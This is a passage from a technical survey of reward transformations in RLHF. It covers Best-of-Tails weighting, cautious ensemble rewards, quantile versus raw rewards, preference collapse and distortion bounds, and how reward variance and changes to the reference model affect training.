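where r lies between 0 and 1 and λ plays the role of the penalty weight. The weight approaches exp(r/λ) as α falls to 1, and it is linear at α = 2. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 has about 22,000 times the weight of a response that scores 0 when α is close to 1, 36 times when α is 1.5, and 11 times when α is 2.

Best-of-Tails derives its weights from a penalty based on the Tsallis divergence, (E_ref[w^α] − 1)/(α − 1), which approaches KL as α approaches 1 and equals chi-squared at α = 2. The exact optimum for this penalty subtracts a constant from the reward so that the probabilities sum to 1. For α above 1, this constant does not cancel when the weights are normalised, but the printed formula omits it. As a result, at α = 2 Best-of-Tails never gives a positive score zero weight, while the rule of Huang and colleagues can discard all responses that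 score below λ.

To choose α, Hsu and colleagues estimate the prompt's tail index κ with a Hill estimator and set

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

κ₀ is usually set to the median estimate across prompts, so a typical prompt gets α = 1.5. Where many responses score near the maximum, κ is large and the method moves towards linear weights. Where high scores are rare, it moves towards exponential weights to find them.

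Their argument for this choice weighs the gain in proxy reward against the possible damage from errors, but it overstates the danger of exponential weights. For large κ, the damage term in their bound is ε/(4λ²κ), or 25·ε/κ at λ = 0.1. If u is the gap between a score and the maximum, the derivation replaces 1 − exp(−u/λ) with u/λ, which is accurate only when λ is large. Without this replacement, the term is about 1.1·ε/κ. On prompts with large κ, the corrected comparison at λ = 0.1 favours linear weights only if ε exceeds about half the reward range.

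The experiments provide more direct support. Hsu and colleagues varied N from 1 to 1,024 on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, using several reference and reward models. As N grew, accuracy tended to peak and then decline with best-of-N and exponential weighting, while it levelled off early with linear weighting. Best-of-Tails reached higher peak accuracy than linear weighting and avoided the decline. The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where another reward model was used in place of human judgement.

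The method still requires an upper limit on the reward model's scores, so these experiments do not test it on rewards that are heavy-tailed in the Goodhart sense.

### A distribution in place of a single score

The methods so far use only the score that a reward model gives. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes predicting a distribution p(r | x, y) over possible rewards for each response, for instance by training several reward models. Training then uses a cautious summary of that distribution:

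r̃(x, y) = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary chooses Q to minimise the average reward plus a penalty, β·KL(Q ‖ p). The minimum is r̃, reached when Q is proportional to p·exp(−r/β). If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals μ − σ²/(2β).

In 2024, Coste and colleagues had proposed three ways to combine several reward models: taking their average, taking their minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The cautious formula gives the average as β grows and the minimum as β falls to zero. The variance rule is its version for normal distributions. Suppose eight reward models score a response at 5 and two score it at 0:

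| β | Exact cautious reward | Average minus σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −18.2 |

For small β, the variance rule gives a value far below the lowest score, which none of the models supports.

#### When the cautious reward is finite

A heavy upper tail in p causes no problem, because exp(−r/β) is tiny for large r. If p is the Pareto distribution with P(r > t) = 1/t², the cautious reward at β = 1 is about 1.5, while the mean is 2. The optimistic version, β·log E_p[exp(r/β)], is infinite for every β.

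Whether the cautious reward is finite depends on the lower tail of the rewards. If the probability of very low rewards falls exponentially, with P(r < −t) = exp(−t), the cautious reward is finite only for β above 1. If the lower tail is heavy, it is minus infinity for every β. A finite set of reward models always gives a finite value, which can hide this problem. *A Unifying Lens* recommends quantile-based caution in such cases. One such measure, CVaR, is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, and it is finite whenever the mean is.

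The partition function Z can be infinite even when the cautious reward r̃ is finite for every response, because Z depends on how r̃ varies across responses. If every reward model scores a response at 10,000, r̃ is also 10,000. The cautious reward limits an extreme score when the models disagree, because with K reward models r̃ is at most β·log K above the lowest score. If one of five models scores a response at 10,000 and the others score it at 2, r̃ at β = 1 is only 2.2, while the average is about 2,002.

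Suppose five reward models have independent errors with the Pareto tail 1/t². A very high cautious reward then requires all five to make large errors on the same response, and the probability that all five errors exceed t is about 1/t¹⁰. This tail is still heavy, so Z remains infinite in theory, but an error above 10,000 occurs about once in 10⁴⁰ responses instead of once in 10⁸. Real reward models often share training data and make the same mistakes, which weakens this protection.

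The paper reports no experiments with language models. It also notes that the variance is hard to estimate from few reward models, with a relative error of about 71% for five models. It suggests using the same β for the penalties on the policy and the adversary, which is a simplification because a developer may want to be very cautious about the reward but penalize the policy only weakly.

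## What information is lost when rewards are compressed into a fixed range?

Keeping the raw reward and changing the penalty or the selection rule is worthwhile only if the raw scale contains useful information. It doesn't for a single prompt with no KL penalty, because the best policy returns the top response. Any two rewards with the same ranking therefore lead to the same policies, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) observes. Compression can lose useful information when a policy must weigh reward against a penalty, when one objective covers many prompts or people, or when training stops before reaching the optimum.

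### How bad is a bad response?

Suppose a disastrous response is at quantile 0.01 of the reference model's responses and a merely poor one is at 0.02. The quantile reward separates them by 0.01, the same gap as between two good responses at 0.98 and 0.99. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, this gap changes the odds of the poor response relative to the disastrous one by about 10%. A raw reward that scored the disastrous response 20 points lower would change those odds by a factor of e²⁰⁰.

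However, the optimal policy for the quantile reward at β = 0.1 makes both responses much rarer than they are under the reference model, by factors of about 2,000 and 1,800. The worst 1% of the reference model's responses make up only one in 210,000 of the policy's responses. How the policy divides that small share between poor answers and disasters matters only if a disaster is enormously harmful. If a disaster does a million times as much harm as a poor answer, one disaster in 210,000 responses does as much harm, on average, as nearly five poor answers per response.

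This protection is much weaker where disasters are common. For example, if the reference model usually complies with a request for dangerous instructions, many of the disastrous responses have high quantiles because they outscore other disasters. The table compares how often the optimal policy produces disasters under the quantile reward and under a raw reward that scores every disaster 10 points below every safe response.

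| Disasters among reference responses | Quantile reward, β = 1 | Quantile reward, β = 0.1 | Raw reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.0005% | 0.00005% |
| 10% | 6% | 0.008% | 0.0005% |
| 50% | 38% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 85% | 37% | 0.04% |

In the last row, the best disaster is at quantile 0.9, next to the worst safe response, so the 10-point gap between them has disappeared. Updating the reference model prevents most of the disasters. If the policy that produces 37% disasters becomes the new reference model and the developer recomputes the quantiles, a second round at β = 0.1 lowers the share to 0.2%.

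The raw reward has an advantage only if the 10-point gap exists. As Whitfill and Slocum's comparison of spelling errors with dangerous medical advice showed, fitted gaps measure how reliably people agree, not how much harm a response does. A disastrous response whose danger only an expert would notice may score just below a harmless one, or even above it.

### How much does each prompt matter?

Training on raw rewards changes the policy most on prompts where those rewards vary most. If the raw rewards are normally distributed and β = 1, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference model is 0.005 nats on a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 50 nats on a prompt with a standard deviation of 10. With the quantile reward, the divergence is 0.04 nats on both prompts.

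If one point of raw reward has the same value on every prompt, equal treatment is inefficient. With normal scores of standard deviation s, a divergence of KL nats can raise the average score by s·√(2·KL). A developer who can afford 50 nats across the two prompts does best to spend almost all of them on the second, for a total gain of 100 points. Splitting them equally gains at most 71 points. In general, an equal split achieves a share of the possible gain equal to

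(average of s)/√(average of s²).

This share is 95% for standard deviations of 1 and 2, so the loss is serious only when one standard deviation is many times the other.

Such large differences may not reflect the stakes, because the spread of Bradley–Terry scores depends on how predictable people's choices are. Suppose 99.99% of labellers prefer the right answer to a wrong one on a trivia question, but only 60% do on a question about a drug dose, because most can't judge it. The fitted score gaps are 9.2 and 0.4. If the spreads of the scores are in the same proportion and the scores are normally distributed, training on the raw scores allows about 500 times as much divergence on the trivia question. Ranking removes this distortion but assumes, just as arbitrarily, that all prompts matter equally.

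A developer who knows from another source how much is at stake in each prompt can multiply that prompt's quantile reward by a weight w(x). This gives the same optimal policy as using a penalty weight of β/w(x) for that prompt, so the partition function Z still has a closed form.

### What happens to people with strong preferences?

Preference data usually come from many people. Suppose the reference model gives two responses, A and B, with equal probability. Of the people who will use the model, 49% value A at 1 and B at 0, while 51% value B at 0.01 and A at 0. Averaged over these users, A is worth 0.49 and B is worth 0.0051.

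If the developer computes quantile rewards separately for each person, each person's preferred response gets 0.75 and the other gets 0.25. When 51% of people prefer B, the averages are 0.495 for A and 0.505 for B, and at β = 0.1 the policy returns B 52% of the time. The more usual procedure pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model and ranks its scores. B then gets 0.75 and A gets 0.25 whether 51% or 99% of people prefer B, and the policy returns B 99.3% of the time in both cases.

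Raw rewards preserve the size of the majority, but they don't solve the problem. If 51% of people prefer B and everyone always chooses the response they prefer, the pooled Bradley–Terry gap is log(51/49), or 0.04, and the policy returns B 60% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, it returns B 98% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper shows that this can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, because the KL penalty passes the reference model's biases on to the policy.

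There is also an argument for ranking separately for each person, because this gives everyone the same influence on the average and nobody can gain influence by exaggerating. Adding up raw values would require a common scale for different people's satisfaction, which preference comparisons don't provide.

#### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value is lost when training relies on comparisons from people who disagree. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers a to b with probability

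σ(k·(u(a) − u(b))).

The constant k determines how reliably people choose the response they value more. Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it is not the KL weight. A training method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy within a given KL limit could achieve, divided by the trained policy's average utility. This ratio is calculated for the worst case over all populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is the best possible, and a distortion of 5 means that training may achieve only a fifth of the possible utility.

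If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2)·(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)).

This is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10. The proof uses a population in which every response wins exactly half of its comparisons. With k = 10, 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority's utility gap is 100 times as large as the majority's, but it moves their choices only 20 times as far from an even split because the logistic function flattens out. The two groups' choices therefore cancel exactly, and the comparisons don't reveal that the special response has five times the average utility of any other.

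The unavoidable distortion grows without limit as k increases. When people always choose the response they value more, their choices don't depend on how strongly they prefer it. An exact rank discards the same information. Random error in people's choices is useful because people make fewer mistakes when their preference is stronger.

One method achieves the lowest possible distortion. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit beats in more than half of comparisons. To see why this works, let L = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(k) − ½)/k be its average slope from 0 to k. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

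σ(k·(u − v)) − ½ ≤ k·(L·u − ℓ·v).

Averaging both sides over people and responses replaces u and v with the average utilities of two policies. Since the trained policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, the left-hand side is at least 0. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the trained policy's, and L/ℓ equals the lower limit above.

Standard RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, it chooses the response that wins the highest share of its comparisons, and its distortion is between about k and order k² when k is large. If the opposing responses come from the reference model, this share is the average Bradley–Terry win probability against that model, which is one of the bounded rewards discussed earlier. A policy that maximises that reward therefore has distortion in the same range.

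With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in k. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, almost every comparison involves a popular response c, which the reference model almost never produces, so the policy must in practice choose between a and b. Both nearly always lose to c. Most people value a at 1/k and b at 0, but a tiny minority values b at 1. With k = 10 and a minority of 0.018%, b wins 0.023% of its comparisons with c and a wins 0.021%. RLHF therefore prefers b, which leaves the majority worse off this time, even though a has about 550 times the average utility of b.

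#### Clipped rewards

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, took up this question for RLHF with reward clipping. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the two distributions, not to RLHF as such. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. In what they call a representative regime of KL regularisation, the distortion is of order

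k·B,

up to logarithmic factors, and this rate holds as both an upper and a lower bound. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order k, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

The two results are compatible because the exponential example requires an extreme mismatch. Under its KL limit of log 2, a policy could still return c once in every thousand responses unless the reference probability of c were below about 10⁻³⁰⁴. B is then at least 700, so with k = 10 the bound allows a distortion in the thousands.

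A method that clips rewards can thus still achieve nearly the best guarantee that comparisons allow, if the developer collects the comparisons on the reference model's own responses. That guarantee is still weak when people choose reliably. At k = 10, even the best method may lose four fifths of the possible utility in the worst case.

#### Different policies for different groups

A developer can recover some of the lost information by using what they know about each user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method for training a policy that responds differently to members of different groups, such as experts or parents. With one comparison per person, the method approaches the same distortion limit in every group at once, even if the groups overlap. A group's limit falls towards 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite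 response and the KL constraint allows the policy to give that response every time.

The method was tested on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and utility was measured from other people's ratings. In the group that fared worst, the method's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a single policy trained by Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the single policy was worse for some groups than no training. The simulated comparisons followed the ratings exactly, except that ties were broken at random. This corresponds to infinite k, where the worst-case theory gives no guarantee. With k = 4, the distortion was 1.09 for the method and 1.27 for the single policy.

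### How quickly does the policy learn?

A transformation that leaves most rewards nearly equal slows policy-gradient training. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward under the starting policy. The bound applies beyond the first steps because low variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small as well as the gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

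The quantile reward avoids this kind of slow start. If scores are continuous and training starts from the reference model, the quantile reward is uniform at the start, so its variance is always 1/12, or about 0.083. The variance of a sigmoid reward can be much smaller. If raw scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the sigmoid of reward minus a fixed reference score has a variance of at most about 0.0006, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. If all prompts were like this, the lower limit on training time would be about five times as high as for the quantile reward, other things being equal.

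The quantile reward's signal weakens later in training, as the rewards of good responses cluster near 1. At the optimum for β = 0.1, the variance of the quantile reward under the policy has fallen from 0.083 to 0.010. If the raw scores were normally distributed, training on them directly would leave their variance unchanged.

In Razin and colleagues' experiments with the compressed reward, a reward model's variance was more strongly correlated with the increase in true reward than its accuracy was. After one pass through the data, the correlation was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses, partly because the perfectly accurate compressed reward trained so slowly. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. In the first few passes, training on some learned reward models raised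 the true reward faster than training on the uncompressed true reward did.

High variance is not enough to ensure that a reward model improves the true reward. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score for every starting policy, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. Which reward model produced the highest true reward depended on the starting policy. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen, although their proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every response. A developer therefore can't judge whether a compressed reward will train well without checking how it varies on the responses of the model being trained.

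### What if the reference model changes?

Replacing the reference model changes a quantile reward as well as the KL penalty, whereas a raw reward stays the same. Suppose the old reference model's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and the new one's with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Improving a response's score from 2 to 3 adds 0.02 to its quantile under the old model and 0.34 under the new one.

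Compressing rewards into a fixed range can reverse the order of two policies ranked by average reward. Suppose the first policy always scores 2, and the second scores 3 four times in five and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 2.4, but clipping rewards at 2 lowers its average to 1.6 and leaves the first policy's unchanged.

| Policy | Average raw reward | Average quantile, old reference | Average quantile, new reference |
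|---|---|---|---|
| Always scores 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Scores 3 (80%) or 0 (20%) | 2.4 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Few of the old reference model's responses score above 2, so the second policy gains little from its best responses, and its occasional poor ones decide the comparison. Against the new model, a score of 2 is only average, so the best responses count for much more. Results from projects that rank against different reference models are therefore not comparable, even if the projects use the same reward model.

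This dependence is appropriate when a developer wants to know whether a new model is better than the current one. A developer who wants a stable objective can store the old reference scores and keep ranking against them after changing the model used in the penalty. However, the quantiles are then no longer uniform under the new reference model, so the closed formula for Z fails.

Quantile rewards raise a further difficulty when there are several reference models, because the reward has a different value for each one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact optimum when the penalty is a weighted average of the divergences from the models. This optimum is the same as for a single reference model whose probability for each response is proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the original models' probabilities. The analysis assumes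 one reward that does not depend on the reference models.

The developer could average these values, or rank each response against the geometric-mean model. If the old and new models above have equal weights, and both divide probability in the same way among responses with equal scores, the geometric-mean model's scores are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A response that scores 2 then has an average quantile of 0.74 but a quantile of 0.84 under the geometric-mean model. The average is easier to estimate, because the developer can draw each opponent from one of the two models at random. However, it is not uniform under the geometric-mean model, so Z again has no closed formula. Ranking against the geometric-mean model keeps the formula, but nobody has trained that model, so the developer would have to approximate samples from it, for example by reweighting responses from the existing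 models.
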